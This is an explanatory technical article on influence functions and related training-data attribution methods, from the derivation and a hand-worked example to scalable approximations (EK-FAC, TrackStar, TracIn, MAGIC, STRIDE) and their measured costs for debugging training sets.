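# Influence functions for debugging training sets, and why the pattern shared by influential examples is hard to see

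## What an influence score estimates

An influence function estimates how a trained model's prediction would change if one of its training examples counted for slightly more or slightly less. Statisticians developed the technique in the 1970s, and since 2017 machine-learning researchers have used it to trace a model's errors back to its data. A developer computes a score for every example in the training set, sorts the examples by score and reads the top of the list, hoping to find the faulty data there. The technique belongs to training data attribution, the family of methods that score training examples by their contribution to a model's behaviour. (Some papers call it "instance attribution".)

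Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, built a debugging example from hospital records. They trained a logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, on about 20,000 diabetic patients from more than 100 US hospitals to predict whether a patient would be readmitted within 30 days. The data contained 24 children under ten, 3 of whom had been readmitted. Koh and Liang removed 20 of the children who had not been readmitted, so 3 of the remaining 4 were readmitted patients. The resulting model misclassified many of the children in the test set.

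A developer who saw those errors without knowing about the deletion might naturally check the model's coefficient for being a child. Koh and Liang checked it and found that 14 of the 127 features had larger coefficients, so it didn't stand out. They then picked one misclassified child at random and computed every training patient's influence on that prediction. The four children in the training set were 30 to 40 times as influential as the next patients in the ranking.

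The misclassified child is the query, meaning the test prediction, or set of predictions, that the developer wants to explain. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (Madsen, Reddy and Chandar, 2021) sorts the several ways to explain a query by the question each one answers. Its example is an invented classifier of film reviews that mistakes "handsome but unfulfilling suspense drama" for praise. Feature attribution is used to find which words of the review mattered most for the mistake, and other methods look for a change of wording that would flip the prediction. Influence functions are used to find which training examples pushed the model towards the mistake.

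### Loss, gradient and Hessian

A model's parameters are the numbers that training adjusts. The hospital model has one coefficient per feature, and a large language model has billions of weights. The loss measures how badly the model does on one example. For classifiers, it is usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the correct label. The film classifier gave the correct label, negative, a probability of 0.18 for the suspense drama review, a loss of about 1.71. For "we never feel anything for these characters" it gave the correct label a probability of 0.95, a loss of about 0.05.

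Training looks for the parameters with the lowest average loss over the n training examples. Write L(z, θ) for the loss on an example z at parameters θ, and θ₀ for the trained parameters. Then

θ₀ = the θ that minimises (1/n) Σ L(zᵢ, θ)

The gradient, ∇L, lists how fast the loss changes as each parameter changes. At θ₀ the gradients of all the training examples add up to zero, because otherwise a small step downhill would lower the average loss and θ₀ would not be the minimum. Nearly every example's own gradient is nonzero, so its loss would be lower at slightly different parameters.

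The Hessian, H, is the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss. It describes how sharply the loss curves upward as the parameters move away from θ₀. The training data constrain the parameters tightly in directions where this curve is sharp, because even a small movement raises the loss a lot, but in flat directions many different values fit the data almost equally well.

### The derivation

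Leave-one-out retraining measures an example's contribution directly, by deleting the example, training again on the rest, and measuring how the loss on the query changes. This takes one full training run per example, which is infeasible for a large model. An influence function instead considers a tiny change in the example's weight, whose effect on the loss can be calculated with calculus, without retraining.

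Koh and Liang give the derivation, and Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, go through it again in smaller steps. It begins by adding some extra weight ε to one training example z:

θ(ε) = the θ that minimises (1/n) Σ L(zᵢ, θ) + ε L(z, θ)

At ε = 0 this is ordinary training, so θ(0) = θ₀. For any other ε the minimum lies somewhere else, and at the new minimum the gradient of the new objective is zero:

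(1/n) Σ ∇L(zᵢ, θ(ε)) + ε ∇L(z, θ(ε)) = 0

Since this holds for every small ε, the derivative of the left side with respect to ε is zero as well. The sum contributes the Hessian multiplied by the movement of the parameters, dθ/dε. The product contributes ∇L(z, θ₀) and one further term, the curvature of the loss on z itself, which carries a factor of ε and so vanishes at ε = 0. (That term matters again when an example leaves the data altogether.) What remains is

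H · dθ/dε + ∇L(z, θ₀) = 0

and therefore

dθ/dε = −H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ₀)

This is the rate at which the trained parameters change as z gains weight. It has a minus sign because extra weight on z moves the parameters towards a lower loss on z.

A developer usually cares about the query q more than about the parameters. By the chain rule, the query loss changes at the rate of the query's own gradient times the movement of the parameters:

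I(z, q) = −∇L(q, θ₀)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ₀)

The influence score of training example z on query q, written I(z, q), is the negative of the query gradient times the inverse Hessian times the training gradient. The raised T in the formula means that the lists on either side of it combine into a single number. If a query consists of several predictions, its score is the sum of the scores for each prediction.

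If the score is positive, extra weight on z raises the loss on the query, so z is harmful for that query. If it is negative, extra weight lowers the loss, so z is helpful. Each example has weight 1/n in ordinary training, so removing z corresponds to ε = −1/n, and the predicted change in the query loss is −I(z, q)/n. Removing a harmful example should therefore lower the loss, and removing a helpful one should raise it.

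Papers differ on the sign of the score, and a reader who overlooks the difference will start from the wrong end of the list. Koh and Liang define the score as above but report its negative, so that the most helpful examples have the largest values. In the hospital case, they describe the one child who did not return, who was helpful to the query, as having a very positive influence, and the other three, who were harmful, as having very negative ones. Sindlinger and colleagues drop the minus sign because they estimate the effect of reducing an example's weight. Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025), in *Rescaled Influence Functions*, also differentiate with respect to removal, and they build the Hessian from the sum of the losses instead of the average, which absorbs the factor 1/n.

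### What each factor does

The training gradient is large for examples that the model fits badly. In logistic regression, its size is proportional to the probability that the model assigns to the wrong label, so an outlier or a mislabelled example can have a lot of influence, while an example whose given label the model predicts with near certainty has almost none.

The query gradient weights each parameter change by how much it affects the query's loss. An example that shifts a thousand parameters still scores zero if the query's loss does not depend on any of them.

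The inverse Hessian sits between the two gradients and converts the training example's gradient into a change in the parameters. Koh and Liang describe it as the resistance of the other training points. If those points vary little along some direction, they barely constrain the parameters in that direction, and a single example can move the parameters far.

Koh and Liang also tested the formula with parts removed. The model was a logistic regression that separates handwritten 1s from 7s, and the query was an image of a 7. Without the inverse Hessian, the formula scored every 7 in the training set as helpful and every 1 as harmful. This happens because pixel values are never negative, so the dot product of two images is never negative either, and the labels alone decide the sign. With the Hessian restored, many of the 7s were scored as harmful. One of them looked so unlike the query that training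 on it made the model less likely to classify the query as a 7. When Koh and Liang removed the training-loss term instead, the formula greatly overestimated the influence of many images whose real influence was close to zero. A search for the training images most similar to the query would make both errors, since it uses neither term.

The derivation assumes a smooth training loss that curves upward in every direction, and parameters exactly at its minimum. Neural networks usually violate these assumptions. A large model's Hessian is also too large to store, so its influence scores are always approximations of the formula.

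### A worked example

The simplest model for checking the formula by hand is an average. Suppose the training values are 1, 2, 3 and 10. The model has a single parameter θ, and its loss on a value z is half the squared error, ½(θ − z)². The average loss is lowest when θ is the mean of the training values, so θ₀ = 4. If the query is the value 1, its loss at θ₀ is ½ × 3² = 4.5.

The gradient of the loss on a value z is θ − z. At θ₀ = 4 this is 3 for the query, 3 for the training value 1 and −6 for the training value 10. The second derivative is 1 everywhere, so H = 1 and the inverse Hessian changes nothing. The score of the 10 is −(3 × −6) = +18, which makes it harmful, because it pulls the mean away from the query value of 1. The score of the training value 1 is −(3 × 3) = −9, which makes it helpful. Removing one of the four training examples corresponds to ε = −1/4, so the predicted change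 in query loss is −4.5 without the 10 and +2.25 without the 1.

Retraining takes no effort here. Without the 10 the mean is 2 and the query loss is 0.5, a change of −4.0. Without the 1 the mean is 5 and the query loss is 8, a change of +3.5. The other two values go the same way:

| Training value | Influence score | Predicted change in query loss on removal | True change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −9 | +2.25 | +3.50 |
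| 2 | −6 | +1.50 | +2.22 |
| 3 | −3 | +0.75 | +1.06 |
| 10 | +18 | −4.50 | −4.00 |

The influence scores all have the right sign and are in the right order. Their magnitudes are roughly a third too small for the three helpful values and an eighth too large for the 10.

The four scores add up to zero because the training gradients add up to zero at the minimum. So even a flawless training set contains harmful examples for almost any query, and a harmful example need not be faulty. The 10 may be a good measurement. Harm also depends on the query. For a query of 6, the gradient is −2 and the score of the 10 becomes −12, making it the most helpful example in the set. For a query of 4, which the model already predicts exactly, every score is zero.

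### Reweighting and removal

The derivation is correct, but the sizes are wrong because the score is a rate of change at ε = 0. It is very accurate for small changes in weight. If the training value 1 has its weight reduced from 0.25 to 0.24, the formula predicts that the query loss will rise by 0.09, and the true rise is 0.091. Removing the value reduces its weight to zero, and two errors build up over that larger change.

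One error is in the estimated parameter. When the 10 is removed, the formula moves the mean from 4 to 2.5, but the true mean falls to 2. The missing 0.5 comes from the term that vanished in the derivation. Removing one of the four values leaves the training loss with three quarters of its former curvature, so the same gradient moves the mean 4/3 as far. The influence function leaves out this extra movement because it uses the old Hessian.

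*Most Influential Subset Selection* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2024) gives the general rule for linear regression. Removing an example changes the parameters by exactly the influence estimate divided by 1 − h, where h is the example's leverage, a measure of how far its inputs lie from those of the others. The mean is a regression whose only input is a constant, so each of the four values has leverage 1/4, and dividing by 3/4 gives the missing factor of 4/3.

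The other error arises because the chain rule treats the query loss as linear, although it is quadratic. If the mean moves by Δ, the query loss becomes ½(3 + Δ)², a change of 3Δ + ½Δ², and the formula keeps only 3Δ. For the training value 1, both errors make the prediction too small. The true Δ is +1, so the loss changes by 3 + 0.5 = 3.5, but the formula uses Δ = 0.75 and predicts 2.25. For the training value 10, the two errors have opposite signs. The true Δ is −2, so the loss changes by −6 + 2 = −4, but the formula uses Δ = −1.5 and predicts −4.5. The prediction is closer for the 10 than for the 1 mainly because its errors partly cancel.

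Using only four examples exaggerates the problem. *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects* (2019) argues that removing one example from a large training set is a small perturbation, so a first-order estimate should be accurate. For a mean of 20,000 values, the factor of 4/3 would shrink to 20,000/19,999.

Even with a large training set, influence functions can get the ranking that developers read wrong, because leverage can differ greatly from one example to the next. Hu and colleagues show a regression in which one point gets the top influence score, but removing another, the one with the highest leverage, changes the test prediction most. Rubinstein and Hopkins find that influence functions tend to underestimate the effect of removals when a model has about as many parameters as training examples, or more. To correct this, they compute each example's effect with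 the Hessian that remains after its removal. For logistic regression, this again means dividing by 1 − h, with a leverage adapted to that model, and it adds little computation.

### From robust statistics to machine learning

The formula is much older than its use on neural networks. Frank Hampel's *The Influence Curve and Its Role in Robust Estimation* (1974) studied the first derivative of an estimator as a guide to robustness, or how well an estimate holds up when the data depart a little from the assumed model. Jaeckel had written about a similar idea, called the "infinitesimal jackknife", in 1972. Regression analysts wanted a more practical way to spot the observations on which a fitted line depends. Cook's *Detection of Influential Observation in Linear Regression* (1977) proposed a measure of how much each data point contributes to a least-squares fit. Koh and Liang credit the formula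 for how the parameters move to Cook and Weisberg's *Residuals and Influence in Regression* (1982).

Cook (1986) reported that others had tried to base the perturbation of single-case weights on Hampel's influence curve, but he suspected that the curve might hinder more than it helped.

Most early experiments were tiny. Koh and Liang mention one by Cook and Weisberg with 24 observations and 10 parameters. Koh and Liang's own test on handwritten digits had 55,000 examples and 7,840 parameters, and they also tried the method on convolutional neural networks. They could work at this scale because they approximated the product of the inverse Hessian and the query gradient without forming the Hessian. A developer computes that product once per query and combines it with the gradient of each training example.

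### From a score to a diagnosis

Sometimes the fault is in individual examples, such as mislabeled emails, and reading the list of influential examples is enough to find it. Often the fault is a pattern across many examples, none of which is wrong on its own. Such a pattern is usually called an artifact, meaning a feature that goes with a label in the training data but not in the task the model is meant to learn.

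Pezeshkpour, Singh and colleagues (2021) define an artifact more exactly in *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts*. Let f(x) be 1 if the text x has the feature and 0 if it does not. The feature is an artifact if f(x) correlates with the label in the distribution that produced the training data, but not in an ideal distribution for the task. To approximate the ideal distribution, they suggest imagining that expert annotators label a careful sample of the texts the model will be used on. A given model may not exploit the artifact, and a model that does may not exploit it for a particular query.

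Their illustration is a classifier of toxic tweets that has learned to associate toxicity with exclamation marks and with African American Vernacular English. The query is a harmless tweet, "yo! that's sick", and an influential training example is "shut up!". The procedure that they propose for finding such artifacts runs from the choice of a validation set to a test of the suspected feature. With a check of the scores and a repair added, the whole job goes like this:

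1. Choose the query. Pezeshkpour and colleagues suggest an ordinary validation set or a small set of deliberately difficult cases, and they consider building a useful set the hardest part of the procedure.
2. Compute an influence score for each training example and sort the examples.
3. Remove a few high-scoring examples, retrain, and see whether the query loss changes about as predicted.
4. Read the most harmful and the most helpful examples, and correct any that are plainly wrong.
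5. Work out what the remaining influential examples have in common.
6. Test the guess by changing the suspected feature in validation inputs and watching the predictions.
7. Relabel, remove or add training data, then retrain and evaluate the model again.

Influence functions carry out the second step, but the person reading the list has to do the fifth, as Pezeshkpour and colleagues observe. A score measures how much an example matters for a query, not why it matters. In logistic regression, the reason is lost because the score contains a sum over all the features of the training example, each combined with all the features of the query. One large term or many small ones can produce the same high score. The tweet "shut up!" gets a single score, which doesn't separate the contribution of the insult from that of the exclamation mark.

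An example can also score high without having the property that interests the developer. Sindlinger and colleagues warn that the score may come from another feature that the example shares with the query and that merely tends to occur alongside that property.

In the hospital case, Koh and Liang knew the answer in advance because they had deleted the 20 children themselves. To confirm it, they also had to differentiate the score with respect to the features of the training example. This showed that the child indicator contributed a good deal to the four patients' scores. A developer with only the ranked list would have to notice, from four patient records of 127 features each, that all four patients were children.

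## Choosing how to compute the scores

An influence score combines two gradients with an inverse Hessian. Any deep-learning library can compute the gradients, but nobody can compute the inverse Hessian for a large model, and most methods differ in what they use in place of the Hessian. The right choice depends on the size of the model, the number of queries, and whether the developer still has the checkpoints (copies of the parameters saved during training).

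A model with p parameters has a Hessian with p² entries. Koh and Liang's digit classifier had 7,840 parameters, so its Hessian has about 61 million entries, which an ordinary computer can store and invert. *FASTIF* (Guo, Rajani and colleagues, 2020) used a version of the language model BERT with 14.7 million trainable parameters, which is small by current standards. Its Hessian would have 216 trillion entries and fill about 860 terabytes. With n training examples, forming and inverting the matrix takes on the order of np² + p³ operations, so inversion takes eight times as many operations when the number of parameters doubles.

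The training gradients also require a lot of computation and storage. The formula uses one gradient for every training example. Each gradient has one entry per parameter, so for a model with 8 billion parameters it takes up 32 gigabytes in single precision. A developer can recompute the gradients for each new batch of queries, or compress them once and store them.

### Solving for one query at a time

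Koh and Liang avoided forming the inverse Hessian by approximating its product with the query gradient v = ∇L(q, θ₀) once per query:

s = H⁻¹v, and then I(z, q) = −sᵀ∇L(z, θ₀)

Iterative solvers find s by multiplying H by a series of trial vectors. Each product measures how the gradient changes when the parameters move a little in the direction of the trial vector. Automatic differentiation computes this product without storing H, using a few times as much compute as an ordinary gradient.

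Conjugate gradient finds H⁻¹v by minimising the function ½sᵀHs − vᵀs, whose gradient, Hs − v, is zero at s = H⁻¹v. Each iteration computes one product with the Hessian of the full training set and moves in a direction that preserves the progress of earlier iterations. The method needs positive curvature in every direction, which neural networks rarely have, so implementations use damping, which adds a small constant to the diagonal of H. Conjugate gradient suits small models and a handful of queries, where accuracy matters more than time.

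The stochastic series, usually called LiSSA, replaces the full training set with small random batches. It starts from s₀ = v and repeats

sⱼ = v + (I − Hⱼ)sⱼ₋₁

where I is the identity matrix and Hⱼ is the Hessian of the batch drawn at step j. With a single parameter, a curvature of 0.5 and v = 3, the estimates run 3, 4.5, 5.25, 5.625 and so on towards the correct answer, 6. The series converges only if the curvatures lie between 0 and 2, so users scale the loss down beforehand. It also converges slowly in flat directions. At a curvature of 0.001, 37% of the error remains after 1,000 steps.

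Guo and colleagues ran the recursion for 1,000 to 2,000 steps. They found that a batch of one example was enough if they averaged up to four independent runs, which they could spread over several processors. Each query needs its own run, so the method takes a lot of computation when there are hundreds of queries.

### Narrowing the candidates first

Even after s is computed, the search has to go through the whole training set. Guo and colleagues found that the original procedure took more than two hours on one GPU for a single query on MultiNLI, a set of about 390,000 sentence pairs labelled for whether one sentence follows from the other. Their faster version, FastIF, computes influence scores only for the training examples whose final-layer representations are closest to the query's.

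Keeping 1,000 neighbours cut the time to about 11 minutes. The less compute-intensive settings for the stochastic series reduced it to about 3 minutes. Spreading the work over four GPUs then reduced it to about a minute and a half, some 80 times faster than the original.

However, searching only the query's nearest neighbours misses many of the most influential examples. A subset of 50,000 neighbours contained close to 60% of them, and a subset of 5,000 only about 20%. The fastest setting uses the nearest 1,000, which are all among those 5,000, so it cannot find more. For mispredicted queries, the subset also tended to miss more of the most harmful examples than of the most helpful ones, and developers are usually looking for the harmful ones. FastIF is reasonable for finding some influential examples quickly, but it is riskier for working out what they have in common, because they were already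 selected for similarity to the query.

### Factored curvature

Kronecker-factored approximate curvature, or K-FAC, builds a reusable approximation of the Hessian from small pieces. It first replaces the Hessian with the Fisher information matrix, which is the average of ∇log p ∇log pᵀ, the outer product of the log-probability's gradient with itself, over outputs drawn from the model's own predictions. Sindlinger and colleagues explain that this helps because the Fisher matrix never has negative curvature, so a little damping makes it invertible.

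K-FAC then ignores interactions between layers, which leaves one block per weight matrix. In a linear layer, the weight gradient at one position in a text is gaᵀ, where a is the layer's input and g is the gradient of the loss with respect to its output. K-FAC treats a and g as statistically independent, and the block splits into two factors:

F ≈ A ⊗ S, with A = the average of aaᵀ and S = the average of ggᵀ

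The symbol ⊗ denotes the Kronecker product, which multiplies each entry of one matrix by the whole of the other. The inverse of a Kronecker product is the Kronecker product of the two inverses, so if G is the query's gradient for the layer, multiplying it by the inverse curvature gives S⁻¹GA⁻¹.

The two factors are far smaller than the full curvature block, but they are still large. One of the wide layers in Qwen2.5-7B, an open language model, connects 3,584 inputs to 18,944 outputs. It has 68 million weights, so its full block would have 4.6 quadrillion entries. The two factors together have 372 million entries, more than five times the number of weights.

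The eigenvalue-corrected version, EK-FAC, keeps the directions that the two factors define but remeasures the curvature along each one from the data. It rotates the query gradient into those directions, divides each coordinate by its measured curvature plus the damping, and rotates the result back. Fitting K-FAC takes one pass over the training data, and EK-FAC takes a second. Sindlinger and colleagues saw no clear improvement from the second pass in their tests and left it out.

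Both versions, like the original formula, estimate the effect of reweighting an example near the final parameters. They suit a developer who has only the finished model and the training data and wants to run more than a few queries, because every query can use the same fitted factors.

### Compressed gradients

Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, wanted to search an entire pretraining corpus for thousands of queries. Their method, TrackStar, turns each text into a short vector once and compares vectors from then on:

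G(z) = R^(−1/2) P (∇L(z, θ₀) / √V)

score(z, q) = G(z)ᵀG(q) / (‖G(z)‖ ‖G(q)‖)

V holds a running average of each parameter's squared gradient, which the training optimiser has already computed. Dividing by √V stops a few parameters with huge gradients from dominating the score. P is a random projection that shrinks the gradient to 65,536 numbers while roughly preserving dot products between gradients. R replaces the Hessian. It is the sum of the outer products of each compressed gradient with itself, and is small enough to invert in blocks. A positive TrackStar score marks a helpful example, which is the opposite of the sign convention used here.

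Chang and colleagues computed R by mixing a matrix from the training texts with one from the queries, giving the queries 90 or 99% of the weight. Their queries followed templates such as "Carleton College is located in the following country:", and without the mixture many of the top results merely resembled the template. The mixture reduces the weight of whatever the queries have in common, which helps when the common part is a nuisance. A developer who suspects that all the failing queries share an artifact has reason to be wary of it, because it could also suppress the evidence of that artifact.

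The corpus was C4, a collection of 365 million web texts with 160 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), and the model had 8 billion parameters. The stored vectors filled 87 terabytes. The computation needed to build the index grows in proportion to the size of the model and the data, but after that, each new query needs only its own gradient and a search. TrackStar is therefore the natural choice for many queries on a large corpus.

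The name does not always refer to the same formula. Sindlinger and colleagues leave out the division by √V. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues, 2026) leaves the queries out of R.

### Leaving out the curvature

The cheapest gradient method sets the Hessian to the identity matrix, which leaves the dot product:

I(z, q) ≈ −∇L(q, θ₀)ᵀ∇L(z, θ₀)

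The dot product of the query's gradient and z's gradient estimates how much the query loss would change after one small training step on z, starting from the finished model. It needs no fitting pass and no damping. Because it leaves out curvature, it doesn't account for whether the step would raise the loss on other training examples. Koh and Liang's test on handwritten digits showed that this omission can reverse the sign of a score. The cosine version divides the dot product by the lengths of both gradients.

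TracIn applies the same idea during training. When stochastic gradient descent takes a step of size η on example z, the parameters move by −η∇L(z, θₜ), so the query loss falls by about η∇L(q, θₜ)ᵀ∇L(z, θₜ). TracIn adds up these reductions:

TracIn(z, q) = Σ ηₜ ∇L(q, θₜ)ᵀ∇L(z, θₜ), over the steps t that used z

A positive total means the training example was helpful. In practice, users sum over a few saved checkpoints. Each added checkpoint takes more computation, because it requires gradients for the whole training set.

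TracIn scores an example by its effect when the model trained on it, even if later training would have taught the model the same thing anyway. In principle, this makes it a worse approximation of leave-one-out retraining, but it can detect influence that is no longer visible in the final gradients. Chang and colleagues suspect that their own results miss such influence because the model learns very common facts early, and the gradients of texts that state them have shrunk by the end of training. TracIn is worth considering when the developer has checkpoints and the behaviour probably formed early.

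### Normalising the scores

Dot products reward examples with large gradients. An outlier, a mislabelled example or a very long text can change the loss on almost everything, so it may appear near the top of the list for every query. Relative influence corrects for this by dividing an example's score by a measure of its overall effect:

I_rel(z, q) = I(z, q) / √(∇L(z, θ₀)ᵀH⁻¹∇L(z, θ₀))

The expression under the root is the example's self-influence, the size of its influence on its own loss. Chang and colleagues point out that scaling the curvature-corrected gradients to length one, as TrackStar does, is equivalent to dividing by this root. The examples that rank highest are those that affect the query most relative to their effect on the overall loss.

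Suppose the query gradient is (1, 0), one training example has the gradient (6, 8) and another has (2, 0). The dot products are 6 and 2, so the first example ranks higher. Normalising the gradients gives cosines of 0.6 and 1, so the second example then ranks higher.

Chang and colleagues compared the dot product with the cosine by taking one further training step on each retrieved text and recording how much the probability of the target answer rose. When they searched all of C4 with optimiser-corrected gradients, the average rise was 0.04% for the dot product and 1.95% for the cosine. The dot-product lists often contained long, irrelevant texts, because a text's gradient is a sum over its tokens.

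Normalisation can overcorrect and favour very short texts. Suppose a one-sentence text has a gradient of length 1 that points exactly along the query's, so its cosine is 1. If a longer text contains the same sentence and nine unrelated ones, each with a gradient of length 1 at right angles to all the others, its total gradient has length √10 and its cosine falls to 0.32. The longer text ranks far lower even though the model learned the same thing from it. This follows from the arithmetic, but it is less clear how often it spoils a real list. Chang and colleagues describe stray results in their normalised lists, but these were long or repetitive passages, such as a page that repeats "this entry is only available in English".

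The choice also depends on the kind of fault. Mislabelled examples often have high self-influence, so dividing each score by the square root of the example's self-influence lowers their rank. A developer looking for individual bad examples therefore has a reason to keep the unnormalised scores, while one looking for a pattern specific to the query has a reason to normalise.

### Similarity and representer points

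Nearest-neighbour search, which FastIF uses as a filter, can also serve as a method of its own. If h(x) is the model's final representation of an input x, it ranks training examples by their distance from the query:

distance(z, q) = ‖h(z) − h(q)‖

Computing embedding distances takes one forward pass per training example and no gradients, but it measures similarity rather than influence. Because the distance ignores the training label, two copies of the same text with opposite labels get the same score, though one would probably be helpful and the other harmful. The method works for a first look, or as a baseline that a method needing more compute should beat.

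Representer points bring the label back in. The method applies to a model whose final layer W minimises the average loss plus a penalty β‖W‖² on the size of its weights. At the minimum the gradient of this objective is zero, which makes W a weighted sum of the training representations. The model's output for the query then splits into one term per training example:

Wh(q) = Σ αᵢ h(zᵢ)ᵀh(q), with αᵢ = −gᵢ / (2βn)

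Here gᵢ is the gradient of the loss on zᵢ with respect to the model's output, so an example that the model fits badly gets a large weight. The sum is exact and takes little compute once the final layer meets the condition, which may require retraining that layer. Each term is one example's contribution to the existing model's prediction, not an estimate of how the prediction would change without that example, because removing it would also change the other examples' weights and, in a deep network, the representations. Representer points suit classifiers whose final layer is easy to refit.

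### Following the training run

Influence functions assume that training reached a minimum. Unrolled methods drop this assumption and differentiate through the steps that training actually took. For stochastic gradient descent, let Dₜ be the derivative of the parameters at step t with respect to some extra weight on example z. Then

Dₜ₊₁ = (I − ηₜHₜ)Dₜ − ηₜ∇L(z, θₜ)

where Hₜ is the Hessian of the batch at step t and the last term appears only when that batch contains z. The first term describes how later training preserves or erases the effect of z. At the end of the run, the score is ∇L(q, θ_T)ᵀD_T. TracIn keeps the last term and ignores the first.

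MAGIC computes this derivative exactly. It works backwards from the query gradient at the end of training to the first step, which gives the scores of all training examples in a single sweep. It needs the model's state at every step, which it restores by recomputing from saved checkpoints. *Bergson* (Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways of doing this for a run of N steps. The original scheme takes on the order of N log N computation and log N disk space. *Bergson*'s own scheme takes on the order of N computation but √N disk space, so a run of 10,000 steps needs on the order of 100 saved states instead of about a dozen.

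SOURCE is a cheaper approximation. It cuts the run into a few segments and treats the curvature and gradients as constant within each one. For K steps of gradient descent on the full training set, the recursion then becomes a geometric series, and a segment contributes

−(I − (I − ηH)ᴷ) H⁻¹∇L(z)

If K is very large, the power term vanishes, leaving the influence function. In a direction so flat that training has barely moved along it, the expression is close to −ηK∇L(z), the sort of contribution TracIn would count. SOURCE therefore falls between influence functions and TracIn, depending on how far training has progressed in each direction. It needs one curvature approximation per segment.

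A third method, AdamW-influence, adapts the recursion to AdamW, the optimiser most language-model developers use. It does this by tracking AdamW's running averages and weight decay. It can also work on a random selection of the coordinates in each layer, which takes far less computation.

Quirke and colleagues advise choosing the method closest to full unrolling that the budget allows, and MAGIC's scores also matched retraining best in their tests. Unrolled methods need checkpoints from the training run. Outsiders rarely have these for an open model's pretraining, so they can mostly use unrolled methods only on their own fine-tuning. MAGIC also needs a new backward sweep for each query, although a developer can combine many test cases into one query by averaging their losses.

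### Learning from subsets of the data

Datamodels measure the effect of removing data and don't derive it from gradients at all. The developer trains many models on random subsets of the training set, records each model's loss on the query, and fits a linear regression. In the notation of Dagli, Harrasse and colleagues (2026), in *STRIDE*:

y ≈ Mw

Each row of M marks the examples in one subset with ones and the rest with zeros, y holds the change in query loss for each subset, and w holds the influence of each example. Each influence is an average effect over many training sets, so it depends less on chance variation in a single run. The method requires hundreds of training runs or more, which limits it to small models. Chang and colleagues rule it out for pretraining, where even one run takes a lot of compute.

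TRAK aims at a similar prediction with far fewer models. It treats the network as linear in its parameters, compresses the gradients by random projection, and uses

score(z, q) = φ(q)ᵀR⁻¹φ(z) · (1 − p(z))

where φ is the compressed gradient of the log-odds of the correct output, R is the matrix built from the training examples' φ, and p(z) is the probability the model gives to the correct output for z. Users typically average the scores over a few models trained on different subsets. TRAK works well for classifiers of moderate size. In the language-model experiments of Chang and colleagues, it coped with 300 candidate sentences per query but almost never found the right one among 19.6 million. They put this down largely to its use of log-odds and its lack of unit normalisation.

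STRIDE, a method from June 2026, imitates the subset experiments without retraining. Dagli and colleagues keep the model frozen and, for each subset, learn a small correction to the model's outputs, computed from its internal activations. Each correction has to improve predictions on its subset without changing other predictions. They apply each correction to a query, record the change in loss, and solve for w, assuming that only a few examples matter. In their largest test, they used 1,000 subsets to score 11.4 million training examples.

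Their main experiments used models of 286 million to 1.38 billion parameters, though they also traced single answers from models of 7 and 32 billion. For pretraining data, they report that STRIDE ran more than 12 times faster than the strongest competing methods. STRIDE assumes that few examples are influential, which could be a problem for debugging. An artifact's influence may be spread thinly over thousands of examples, and a solver designed to select a small set could return only a few of them.

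### Swapping the query and the training example

The influence formula is symmetric: exchanging z and q leaves the score unchanged. So a developer can train the model a little on the query and see which training examples' losses change. Berdoz and colleagues do this in both directions. They take ten steps that lower the loss on the query and, from the same starting point, ten steps that raise it, scaling each step by a diagonal approximation of the inverse Fisher matrix. The score is the difference in the training example's loss between the two resulting models:

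score(z, q) = |L(z, θ₋) − L(z, θ₊)|

For small steps, this is proportional to the size of the influence score, with the approximate Fisher matrix in place of the Hessian. The method needs no training gradients, but each query takes two forward passes over the training set, so it suits a few queries and a corpus of moderate size. Berdoz and colleagues tested it on GPT-2-style models trained on up to 230 million tokens. Dropping the absolute value preserves the sign, which is needed to separate harmful from helpful examples.

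### Measured costs and software

In *dattri-LLM*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) timed many of these methods on the same task. They trained three language models on 512 short texts and scored all the texts for 64 queries on one GPU with 183 gigabytes of memory. The times below are in seconds and exclude training.

| Method | GPT-2, 124 million parameters | Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | OLMo-3, 7 billion |
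|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW-influence, 512 coordinates per selection | 10 | 51 | 73 |
| AdamW-influence, 8,192 coordinates per selection | 28 | 103 | 170 |
| AdamW-influence, all coordinates | 1,137 | out of GPU memory | out of GPU memory |
| EK-FAC, compressed | 15 | 50 | 126 |
| EK-FAC, full | 17 | 447 | 3,444 |
| TrackStar | 34 | 289 | 368 |
| SOURCE | 846 | 28,026 | out of disk space |
| MAGIC | 1,265 | out of GPU memory | out of GPU memory |

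Compression makes little difference for EK-FAC on the smallest model but a 27-fold difference on the largest. SOURCE took nearly eight hours on the mid-sized model. Because there were so few training texts, these figures reflect fixed overhead and memory more than the compute needed to search a real corpus.

Running time also depends on the implementation. The AdamW-influence and EK-FAC times come from dattri-LLM, the library Liu and colleagues built, and the others come from Bergson, an open-source library from the research group EleutherAI. Full EK-FAC on the 1.5-billion-parameter model took 447 seconds in dattri-LLM and 4,560 seconds in Bergson.

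dattri-LLM is fast partly because it avoids full gradients where it can. A linear layer's gradient is a sum of products gaᵀ, one per token, so the library can store the vectors a and g and compute exact dot products between gradients from them. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs and a text of 512 tokens, these vectors contain 4.2 million numbers, compared with 16.8 million in the full gradient. For long texts the full gradient is smaller, so the library estimates how much work each method would take for each layer and uses the one that takes less.

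In a separate speed test on four GPUs, dattri-LLM's compressed EK-FAC processed 84 texts per second for a 7-billion-parameter model and 5.6 per second for a 110-billion-parameter model, with 512 tokens in each text. At those rates, processing a corpus the size of C4 would take about six weeks for the smaller model and 21 months for the larger. Liu and colleagues report that dattri-LLM was on average 3.2 times as fast as the fastest competing library. Its lead was smaller when they tested full EK-FAC at equal batch sizes on a 410-million-parameter model. There, dattri-LLM ran about 1.2 to 2 times faster than Bergson and 1.6 times faster than Kronfluence, an older library specialised in K-FAC and EK-FAC.

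Reported memory limits also vary between tests. Quirke and colleagues ran full EK-FAC on a 14-billion-parameter model with both Bergson and Kronfluence, using eight 80 GB GPUs. Liu and colleagues, using four 141 GB GPUs, ran out of memory at 14 billion parameters with Bergson and at 7 billion with Kronfluence. Each team was comparing its own library with rivals, so a developer should run a small trial before relying on either result.

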